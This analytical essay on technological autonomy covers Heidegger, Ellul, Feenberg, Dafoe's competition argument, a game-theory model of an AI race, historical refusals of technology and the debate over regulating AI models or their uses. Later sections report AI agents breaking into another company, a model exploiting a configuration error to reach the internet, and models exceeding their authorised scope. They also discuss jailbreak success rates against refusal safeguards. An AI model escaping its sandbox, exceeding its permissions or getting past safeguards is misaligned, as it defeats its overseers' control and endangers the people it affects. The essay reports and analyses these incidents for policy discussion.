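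This shows at most that a way out is conceivable. People who do not notice that they see everything as stock cannot take it, and Heidegger says that enframing makes this hard to notice. Flipo (2014), in *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique*, observes that few other critics of technology followed Heidegger into a poetic way of thinking that offered nothing politically. He suggests connecting Hölderlin's line instead with the philosopher Ernst Bloch's idea of a concrete utopia, which would involve changing democratic institutions.

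### Heidegger and Ellul

Ellul's main book on technique came out in French in the same year as Heidegger's essay, but neither was a reply to the other. Heidegger had given his lecture the year before, and the essay does not mention Ellul. Mitcham, in *La Technique/Technology*, discusses the two works side by side and reports no exchange between their authors. Commentators brought the two thinkers together, as in *Ellul et Heidegger* (1994), an article in the French journal *Foi & vie*.

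| | Ellul | Heidegger |
|---|---|---|
| **What is autonomous?** | Technique as a whole, which economics, politics and morality no longer steer | The way in which things appear, which people take part in but do not control |
| **By what mechanism?** | People adopt the most efficient method, which creates problems that they solve with further methods | Things already appear to people as stock, so people extract, store and order them |
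| **What is endangered?** | People's freedom to set goals and to judge methods by other standards | People's capacity to see things, and themselves, in any other way |
| **What can people do?** | Recognise the threat in large enough numbers and resolve to change course | Reflect on enframing, use devices without depending on them, and remain open to art |

Heidegger and Ellul both deny that the danger is in the machines. Ellul (1983), in *Ellul and Technique*, repeated that technique is not a collection of machines, methods and products. The two differ mainly over the mechanism behind the danger. Mitcham explains that Ellul contrasts old and modern technology in terms of ordinary experience, since people once used many separate methods without much thought and now consciously compare and improve them. Heidegger's contrast is ontological, meaning it concerns what it is for something to exist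 at all. Roden makes a similar distinction in *In and Out of Control*, where he calls Ellul's account naturalistic. A historian could look for the causes Ellul describes, but it is not clear where to look for Heidegger's.

The two theories also apply to different cases. People running a state mine that wastes half its coal still treat the hill as stock, but the mine is hardly efficient. A pianist may use the most efficient known method of practising without seeing the music as a resource.

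Neither man was simply a pessimist. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, finds a message of freedom and hope in Ellul by reading his book on technique alongside his other writings and his faith. Heidegger's hope is vaguer, since he does not say what anyone should do differently in their daily work.

### Does modern technology have a single essence?

Feenberg, whose grid places both men among the substantivists, agrees with much of Heidegger's criticism. He accepts that technical means are not neutral and that people lose sight of what they sacrifice for them. In his version, people who constantly choose machines make many other choices without realising it, but the machines are not evil and have not taken over.

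Feenberg's objection begins with a dilemma. If enframing is an attitude, people could achieve a free relation to technology without changing any devices. Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental action has refuted this, presumably because a factory pollutes a river whatever its owners' attitude. If enframing is part of how engineers design devices, Heidegger should be able to say which designs would be better. He hints at a gentler kind of technology when he complains about storing up nature's energy, but he never develops the idea.

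Feenberg calls this essentialism because Heidegger explains a product of particular historical circumstances by a fixed and very abstract essence. In Heidegger's account, even quite different machines would still belong to enframing until a new way of revealing arrived, and people could only wait for that. Heidegger said "Only a god can save us" in an interview that *Der Spiegel* published after his death in 1976.

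Heidegger has an answer to part of this. He says that enframing is not a general kind that includes turbines and radio transmitters, as "tree" includes oaks and birches, so he does not have to claim that all modern devices are alike. Feenberg also reports that Heidegger's defenders compare the modern world's technological form to the medieval world's religious one, with power plants as the modern cathedrals. On this reading, enframing is neither just an attitude nor a feature of particular machines. Feenberg answers that we should then expect Heidegger to offer some criteria for reforming these institutions. The comparison supports Feenberg, since people did reform the medieval church.

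Peck defends Heidegger at more length in an undergraduate thesis, *Das Gestell and Human Autonomy* (2015). He argues that enframing threatens human autonomy but can never destroy it, and that people can subordinate enframing to other values once they realise it is not the only way to see the world. He points to two stories, *We* and *The Machine Stops*, in which individuals briefly recover their humanity in strictly regulated societies. Fiction cannot show that real people would do the same, but Heidegger's denial that fate compels anyone supports Peck's reading. Peck concludes that Feenberg's proposals for reform are compatible with Heidegger's ideas and would benefit from them.

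Suppose engineers can build a dam that leaves the river dry for miles, or a more expensive one that keeps the water flowing and lets salmon pass. Peck is right that Heidegger does not forbid anyone to prefer the second. But the essay gives engineers little help with the choice, and a strict follower might complain that fisheries managers treat salmon as stock too. Feenberg's criticism is therefore largely fair, since Heidegger offers no guidance on reform even though he leaves room for it.

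Feenberg also finds the sharp division between craft and modern technology unconvincing, and historical examples support him. Medieval millers dammed streams to store water, and Roman engineers in Spain used stored water to bring down whole hillsides for gold. Heidegger could reply that these were exceptions in societies that also saw rivers and hills in other ways, but then the difference between craft and modern technology would be one of degree.

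### Agriculture and the death camps

In his 1949 Bremen lectures, Heidegger said that agriculture had become a mechanised food industry, in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers and extermination camps, the starving of countries by blockade, and the production of hydrogen bombs. In the 1954 essay he kept only the words about agriculture. Feenberg complains that Heidegger argues so abstractly that he cannot tell electricity from atom bombs, or farming methods from the Holocaust.

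Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, the year he became rector of his university, and remained a member until 1945. The New Atlantis' *Understanding Heidegger on Technology* notes that some people see this as a reason to ignore or reject his thought altogether. It would be a poor reason to dismiss criticism of technology in general, since the Nazi regime, as Flipo points out, glorified technology. But his past makes it harder to give him the benefit of the doubt about the 1949 remark.

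Those who defend the remark say that "in essence the same" does not mean "morally the same". A tractor and a gas chamber can both belong to an age of enframing and still differ in every way that matters legally. In another of the Bremen lectures, Heidegger said that people killed in the camps had become pieces of stock in the manufacture of corpses, which suggests that he saw something terrible in what was done to them. This reasonably answers anyone who thinks he considered farming as bad as murder, but it does not excuse him for leaving out the moral difference. Someone who says that a surgeon and a murderer are doing essentially the same thing because both cut flesh has left out what we most need to know, which is that the surgeon is trying to heal and the murderer to kill.

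Enframing also explains the death camps poorly. It explains slave labour better, because slave-drivers treat people as a resource. In 1942 the German military commander in occupied Poland complained that the removal of Jewish workers was damaging war production, but the killing continued. Men who saw Jews only as a resource would have kept those workers alive. Any adequate explanation has to include hatred, ideology and the people who gave the orders.

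### Can evidence count against Heidegger?

Heidegger argues that the essence of modern technology was already at work, unseen, in modern physics. He admits that the dates seem to count against this, since modern physics began in the seventeenth century and machine technology only in the second half of the eighteenth. He accepts that chronology but maintains that technology's essence was present before the machines. He therefore rejects as an illusion the view, which Bunge would later defend, that technology is applied science.

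Part of this is a sensible historical claim. Physicists learned to treat nature as a set of forces they could calculate, and this may have made it easier for engineers to treat nature as a supply of energy. Historians could look for evidence of that influence. But no date could count against Heidegger's claim about an essence if that essence can be at work for a century without anyone noticing.

Present-day cases raise the same problem. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in keeping with the view of local Māori that the river is a living whole. A power scheme still takes water from its headwaters. The river therefore seems to appear both as a source of electricity and as a living whole, although Heidegger says that enframing drives out every other way of revealing. A defender could answer that he was describing a trend, or that legal personhood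 is just a new way of managing a river. But if such answers are allowed, it is hard to see what would count as a counterexample, as with Ellul's theory.

Some readers will say this is the wrong kind of test. Perhaps Heidegger is more like a critic who points out something in a painting, and we should judge him by whether we then see it too. That is a fair way to judge his description of the forester or the airliner, but it is not enough for claims about a whole age, because one person's experience cannot show how everyone else sees the world.

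### Seeing only stock as a risk

Part of Heidegger's argument holds even without a claim about a whole age. From the late eighteenth century, German foresters learned to calculate how much wood a forest would yield and replanted forests to suit the calculation, often with rows of a single species such as spruce. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how the first plantings did well but later generations of trees often grew worse, partly because the simplified forest had exhausted the soil. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that the foresters had never counted.

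The harm came from a description of the forest that left out much of what people stood to lose, not from foresters misusing a tool or from any fault in the spruces. Ordinary risk assessment can miss this kind of risk, because assessors have to decide what is at stake before they can ask how likely a loss is. At Vajont, the hydraulic model could help SADE decide how high to fill the lake, but not whether the valley should have a lake. This does not prove that enframing was to blame, since SADE wanted to sell electricity and so had a more ordinary reason to ask only about the water level.

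Bunge would tell the planners to add the missing items to their list of side effects. That works for firewood and poor soil, which people can measure. Heidegger would object that if planners also give the river's beauty a number, they imply that enough electricity could make up for losing it. Most people accept such exchanges for some things and refuse them for others. A family may refuse to sell their parents' graves to a developer at any price. No measurement can settle whether a river should be treated the same way, but people who see more in it than water power can say so. If they fail to persuade those who want the electricity, they will need a way to stop the dam.

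## Can a society decline or redirect a technology?

People often stop individual projects. Parliaments cancel dams, and companies drop products that do not sell. Ellul could accept this, since the autonomy thesis is about technology as a whole. A lasting refusal of a useful technology would be harder for him to explain. The political scientist Allan Dafoe also expects such refusals to be rare, but his reason would apply even if people valued many things above efficiency.

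### How competition could take the choice away

Dafoe, who now works at the AI company Google DeepMind, made his argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He observed that scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. He uses it for any claim that emphasises how far technology follows its own course and shapes society, so his definition includes the autonomy thesis.

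In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe described several related claims. "Technological politics" is the idea that people pursue political aims through what they build. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. "Technological momentum" is the idea that a system is hard to change once it is running. A third claim is Winner's idea of technological drift, which nobody controls. People have much more control in the case of technological politics, since whoever plans a boulevard to keep order is in control of it.

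Dafoe also thinks the answer depends on the scale of study. Researchers who look closely at one workshop or one design usually find people arguing and choosing, while those who study centuries find steady trends, such as faster transport and stronger materials. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. Experts who can explain every ripple by wind or thrown stones would be wrong to dismiss that pattern just because nobody yet knows how the Moon could move water. Still, a pattern without an explanation is weak evidence that people lack control, so Dafoe needs to identify a mechanism.

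Dafoe argues that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group is free to ignore a new technology. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, its rivals may lose trade, territory or independence unless they adopt it too. Eventually most surviving societies use it, even if most of them would have preferred that nobody did.

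Military competition can push a society to adopt a technology before it loses a war, because governments try to anticipate what a stronger rival could do to them. Dafoe thinks this is why historians who study events in close detail miss the competitive pressure. They find ministers talking about national greatness when there is no immediate enemy. But this anticipation also makes his theory harder to test, because almost any adoption could count as a response to an imagined threat.

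Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had made a similar argument within Marxist theory, that more advanced technology increases a society's chance of surviving conflict and competition. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of data and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, which increases competition between them. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this, but the finding shows only that rivalry speeds up adoption. Without it, the same countries might have adopted the technologies later rather than refused them.

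Dafoe's theory is easier to test than Ellul's because it implies when refusal should be possible. A society should be able to refuse a technology if it is safe from its rivals, if the technology would give them little advantage, or if the society and its rivals all agree to do without it and can check on each other. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to forecasts in which AI gradually takes over society without real opposition. He draws on the military historian Alex Roland, who also says that technology opens a door but stresses that people decide both whether to invent something and whether to adopt it. Dafoe can agree that people decide, since they can do so under pressure, as a shopkeeper does when he pays a gang for protection. The disagreement is about how much people lose by refusing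 a technology. Jedlička is right that forecasters should not assume this loss is fixed, since strikes, elections and laws can change it.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also make it harder to refuse. Dotson (2015) studied how citizens come to see some technologies as unavoidable, a belief that leads them to discuss how to adapt rather than whether to adopt. Dafoe worries about the opposite mistake, and told 80,000 Hours that campaigners with a naive idea of what is possible will waste their effort where the system counteracts it just as strongly. Because people can make either mistake, it matters which technologies they can refuse.

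### Momentum

The idea of technological momentum comes from the American historian Thomas P. Hughes, who studied how electric power networks grew. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he thought this growth depended on social pressures and limits as well as on the technology and its inventors. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes wrote that historians had come to see technology as interacting with society.

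According to FreedomLab's *Technological momentum*, Hughes thought people can shape a system fairly easily while it is young but can hardly redirect it once it is mature. *Momentum* gives some of the reasons. Large companies buy up their suppliers and try to control the unions that represent their workers. Electricity companies also save money by serving a wide area where people need power at different times of day.

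Suppose, for example, that one town needs 100 megawatts by day and 40 by night, and another needs 40 by day and 100 by night. Separately they need 200 megawatts of generating capacity, but on a shared network they never need more than 140 at once, so joining is cheaper. If one town wants to run its own supply again thirty years later, the two will be 60 megawatts short. They could have stayed apart at the start without losing anything they already had, but separating now means building new power stations.

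People gave the system its direction, so its momentum is not the same as technology having a logic of its own. Momentum does not last forever. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's account to what happens after a system matures, when people may rearrange it, fight over it or let it decline.

Dafoe uses Hughes's work on Britain to illustrate how competition can override a political preference. He says small local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy until the Second World War, when they became too expensive and Britain moved to a national grid. But Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to build the grid in 1926, and much of it was working by the mid-1930s, before the war. The First World War, when munitions factories strained local supplies, is a more plausible cause, but cheaper electricity in peacetime may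 be enough to explain the change, so the case is better evidence of economic pressure than of military pressure.

### A race between two developers

A simple model shows how competition can produce a result that nobody wants. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause work on a risky AI model or race ahead. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
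| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. An observer might easily conclude that nobody can stop the technology.

Now suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races. If B pauses, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 − 2 = 0 by racing and 1 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both developers now do best by pausing. The penalty changed neither the technology nor the developers' wishes, so the race resulted from a lack of enforcement rather than from the technology's own logic.

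The regulator also has to catch developers who race. If it does so with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*. Racing is worth 1 unit more than pausing in either column of the table, so the penalty works only if

2*q* > 1, or *q* > 0.5.

A rule that inspectors can enforce only a quarter of the time would leave both developers racing.

Developers who deal with each other repeatedly may manage without a regulator. Suppose that both pause until one of them cheats, and that both race from then on. Cheating brings 1 extra unit once and costs 1 unit in every later round. If each developer values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, the total cost is

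*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*),

which is at least 1 when *d* is at least 0.5. Developers who care enough about the future will then keep to the pause. But this works only if they can see what the other is doing, and it fails if a single round of cheating could give one of them a permanent lead.

The result also depends on the payoff for racing alone. Suppose it is 2.5 instead of 4, because an accident would hurt the winner too. Each developer would then prefer to pause if the other pauses, and to race only if the other races. Good reason to believe that the other will pause would be enough, without a penalty. So the remedy depends on whether AI companies race because they want to win or because they expect the others to race.

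Ellul might ask who would do the enforcing. A government that punishes its own developers may fall behind another country, so the same table could describe two governments with no regulator above them. The model therefore shows that the right institutions could stop a race, but not that people will manage to create them.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe chose Japan as his example of a society that had gone against competitive pressure. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa family, which ruled from 1603, ended those wars. In the version Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, the new government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese "lost the technology". Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized a similar story.

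In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan with steam-powered warships and demanded that the country open to trade. He returned the next year with more ships and got a treaty. By 1868 the Tokugawa government had fallen, and the new government was buying and building modern weapons as fast as it could.

Historians of Japan dispute the first half of this story. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell describes a countryside with many guns, which peasants used to protect their crops from boar and deer. The authorities licensed and registered guns, and samurai kept practising gunnery, but the guns themselves largely stopped improving. The Japanese also took an interest in foreign weapons before Perry arrived. Takashima Shūhan, who had studied Western gunnery through the Dutch at Nagasaki, demonstrated it to the government in 1841.

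The Japanese therefore controlled the gun rather than uninventing it, and left it much as it was during two centuries in which they fought few wars. This still fits Dafoe's mechanism, since rulers without strong rivals had little reason to pay for better guns, and they changed course quickly when a stronger power arrived. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, adds that the sea gave Japan protection that no state on the Asian steppe could have counted on. But if the rulers had no use for better guns, they were not refusing anything, so the case is less informative than Dafoe suggests about how long a deliberate refusal can last. It is also only one case, which he chose partly because it was unusually clear.

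### Austria's unused reactor

Austria is a better example of deliberate refusal. Its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was ready to start when the government held a referendum on its use on 5 November 1978. About 50.5 per cent of voters said no, a majority of fewer than 30,000 out of some 3.2 million votes, and the reactor never started. That December parliament banned nuclear power stations unless a new referendum approved them, and in 1999 it added a ban to the constitution.

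Austria's rejection of nuclear power is close to the kind of case that would count against Ellul. The country had the technology and had already paid for it, but has gone without it for more than four decades while several of its neighbours ran reactors. Many who voted against the plant were worried about accidents and waste, but some wanted to hurt the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who supported it and had hinted that he might resign if he lost. The refusal has long outlasted him, so it cannot have depended only on opposition to him.

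Dafoe's theory can explain why Austria's refusal of nuclear power lasted. Austria gets more than half its electricity from rivers and can buy more from abroad, some of it from nuclear plants, so going without reactors did not make the country poor or easy to attack. The refusal also had side effects. Austrians still needed the electricity, and power companies later built a coal-fired station at Dürnrohr.

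The vote also shows that momentum has limits. A narrow majority stopped the plant even though the money was spent and the staff were ready. But Austria had only one plant, while France was building dozens of reactors at the time and would have had far more to lose by stopping. After the vote, momentum helped the refusal last, because Austria had no large nuclear industry to lobby for another vote.

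### The ban on biological weapons

Countries can also refuse a technology together. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969. President Nixon's government thought that these weapons added little to the strength of a country that had nuclear weapons, so it lost much less by stopping alone than the model's table assumes.

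The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, and negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

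Because cheating was so unlikely to be detected, the treaty could not stop a government that thought it worthwhile. The race model predicts this when *q* is low, but it does not explain why the other states mostly kept to the ban. The United States did not restart its programme even though its main rival was racing, partly because American officials did not know how large the Soviet effort was. The weapons are also hard to aim and control, and many people find them repugnant.

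Nuclear reactors and biological weapons may be easier to refuse than AI. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that the most profound military effects of technology probably come from general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. A country that gave up electricity would weaken its hospitals and factories as well as its army. If AI is as widely useful, few countries will give it up altogether, but countries could still refuse particular uses of it, or models above a certain level of risk. Austria, similarly, did without nuclear reactors but continued to use electricity.

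### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

If people cannot stop a technology, they may still be able to get protection against it sooner. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* identifies an early attempt in ancient China. The Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, to make conquest impractical.

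Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which he thinks people could have invented before the car. Drivers would have had belts from the start, and nobody would have had to give up driving. This strategy suits his theory because it does not require anyone to fall behind. He also thinks that some inventions have a natural window. People knew the basic methods for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make good use of them, and once they were, somebody was bound to try. If so, one researcher who refuses to publish may delay an invention by only a few years, but that could still give others enough time to prepare for it.

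But a protective invention helps only if people use it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers copy it, yet only about 40 per cent of British drivers wore a belt shortly before the law required it in 1983. More than 90 per cent did afterwards. With AI, it may also be hard to tell protective work from dangerous work, since a system that finds security flaws can help people repair or exploit them.

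### The AI pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered internal use of its most advanced models and their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the weaknesses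 they found. It also barred internet access while training its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

These pauses show that a leading company can sometimes stop despite competition. No law required OpenAI to halt, and it presumably lost time to its rivals. But 11 days is a small loss in a race that lasts for years, and OpenAI always planned to resume once it had improved its security. It also decided for itself when the work was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, found several further vulnerabilities in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

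OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it lost whatever the public release planned for October would have earned. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But a company has selfish reasons not to sell a product that might break into its customers' systems, so the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. A company can also still learn from a model it withholds from the public and build the next one.

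The clearest evidence for Dafoe's mechanism comes from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer who expects to get 1 by pausing alone would reason the same way. The change also shows that a company's promise does little to restrain it in such a race when the company can change the promise itself.

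Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

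If these people mean what they say, the companies may be closer to the version of the model in which each would pause if it trusted the others to do the same. Evaluators inside the companies would then be useful even without any power to punish, because they could tell each company what the others were doing. But supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else commits a company to little, and an executive who wanted to win the race would also have reason to praise the idea. We therefore can't tell from their statements which version is right.

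The United States government could impose the missing penalty, at least on companies in its own country, but it has declined to. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reports in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary. Auditors might raise *q* by making it easier to notice when a company has broken its word, but when the penalty is zero, even certain detection does not change anyone's best choice. A company might still fear for its reputation enough to make small sacrifices.

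The record up to late October 2026 therefore shows that individual firms can stop work for a time, which they have mostly done to fix their own problems. It does not yet show that an industry can stop, which would require the leading developers to halt the same work together, let outsiders confirm it, and not restart even when one of them could gain by doing so.

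## Does the risk of an AI model lie in the model or in its use?

A rule that makes developers halt or slow their work is based on the assumption that at least some of the risk comes from the models they build. Many people in the AI industry reject this and want governments to regulate what people do with AI instead. They apply the instrumental view to policy, reasoning that a model is a means and so the law should deal with the ends people use it for.

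### Motors and blenders

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the education company Coursera and manages an AI investment fund, argued in Time in 2024 that it makes more sense to regulate applications of AI than the models themselves. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he defines a technology as a tool that people can apply to many problems, and an application as a specific version of it that meets particular customers' needs. An electric motor, for example, can go into a blender, a car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng would regulate the blender rather than the motor, because the motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb. He thinks the benefits and harms of AI models, too, almost always come from particular applications.

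Regulating applications has a practical advantage because, as Ng pointed out in a statement to the US Senate, people can decide which outcomes they want from a particular application and regulate accordingly. For example, medical devices should be safe, and underwriting software should not discriminate. Safety is harder to define for a model that can be used for medical devices, underwriting and writing poems.

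Ng was opposing SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

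Ng is right that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, but a duty of reasonable care does not require a guarantee. A fertiliser company cannot be sure that no customer will make a bomb, but it can check who is ordering tonnes of ammonium nitrate. The comparison with motors also leaves out two differences. A motor maker usually cannot see or control how a motor is used after selling it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request and can refuse it. A capable enough model might also help design a bomb, which a motor cannot do.

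California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made two main objections to its scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. It also ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for trivial uses.

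Only Newsom's objection about settings supports Ng. If a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, legislators need a better way to tell which models are dangerous, but they would still be judging models rather than uses. Newsom also agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### What a general model brings to every use

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products (SpringLex, *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*). If 2,000 companies build products on the same model, the products all inherit its abilities and faults. Suppose the model will explain how to sabotage a water pump if someone words the request cleverly. Each company could add its own filter, or the developer could correct the model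 once. The companies usually cannot retrain the model themselves, and some will do nothing about the fault.

People who misuse a model may not have an "application". A hospital that buys diagnostic software is easy to find and has a licence to lose, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a poison has no product or licence. The criminal law already forbids poisoning, but prison does little to deter someone prepared to die, and compensation does little good after thousands of deaths. Ng's approach therefore works best when the authorities can find the users, the users have something to lose, and courts can remedy most of the damage.

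In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and two others (2024) supported SB 1047 because they feared severe risks from the next generation of AI. They called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation and pointed out that it did not create a licensing regime.

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, give up most of their control over it. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. SB 1047's shutdown rule would not have helped with copies that other people hold. Ng replies that open models let academics study advanced systems and find their flaws, and that they stop a few companies from dominating the market. For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the risk. They are less likely to do so for a model that could help many people do catastrophic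 harm, because its release cannot be undone.

A developer that keeps control of a model can stop every use of it at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had launched days earlier. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), and the company had difficulty restricting access by nationality alone. It disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The government was reportedly worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem Anthropic called narrow. The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export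 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The developer's control was effective but crude. The order was about who could use the models, yet customers who were entitled to use them lost access for more than two weeks. Regulating only applications would avoid this disruption, but would leave no quick way to stop a dangerous use that nobody had thought to ban.

### One model under two names

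In September 2026, Anthropic released a second pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in the earlier pair, Fable 5 passed some high-risk requests to a weaker model that could not complete them.

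A simple model shows how identical weights can carry different risks:

expected successful attacks = would-be attackers × share who get past the safeguards × chance of success.

Suppose that 1,000 members of the public want to attack something, and that the model without safeguards would give each of them a 1 per cent chance of success. If Anthropic released it to everyone in that form, we would expect

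1,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 10 successful attacks.

With safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten, the figure falls to

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.

If only vetted people can use the version without safeguards, and five would-be attackers slip through the vetting, it is

5 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.05.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the version with weaker safeguards could be safer as released. An instrumentalist can correctly say that the model stayed the same and the risk changed with the people who had access to it. But the developer chose the safeguards and did the vetting, and neither would have been necessary if the model could not have helped an attacker. As with the flawed design and the careless operator, the harm occurs only when every factor is present, so no fixed share of it is due to the model.

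Such safeguards also hinder legitimate work, because screening software cannot determine whether someone intends to repair a flaw or exploit it. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's safeguards will block some harmless requests. It also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. This is close to what Ng recommends, since the product applies a dangerous capability to one narrow use, but the developer set that restriction.

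OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers at first, then expand access for people defending systems.

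OpenAI's tests suggest why refusals alone might not be enough. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the probability that at least one of ten would work is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

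Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses software that screens for abuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. Even so, a company that doubts its filters has good reason to keep a capability from most users.

### What novices could do in a laboratory

Both companies decided for themselves how dangerous their models were. Independent evidence on what people can do with a model is scarce, partly because collecting it requires observing people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

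Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a virus that researchers commonly use to deliver genes, not a dangerous one. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could contribute and did not test how well those safeguards worked.

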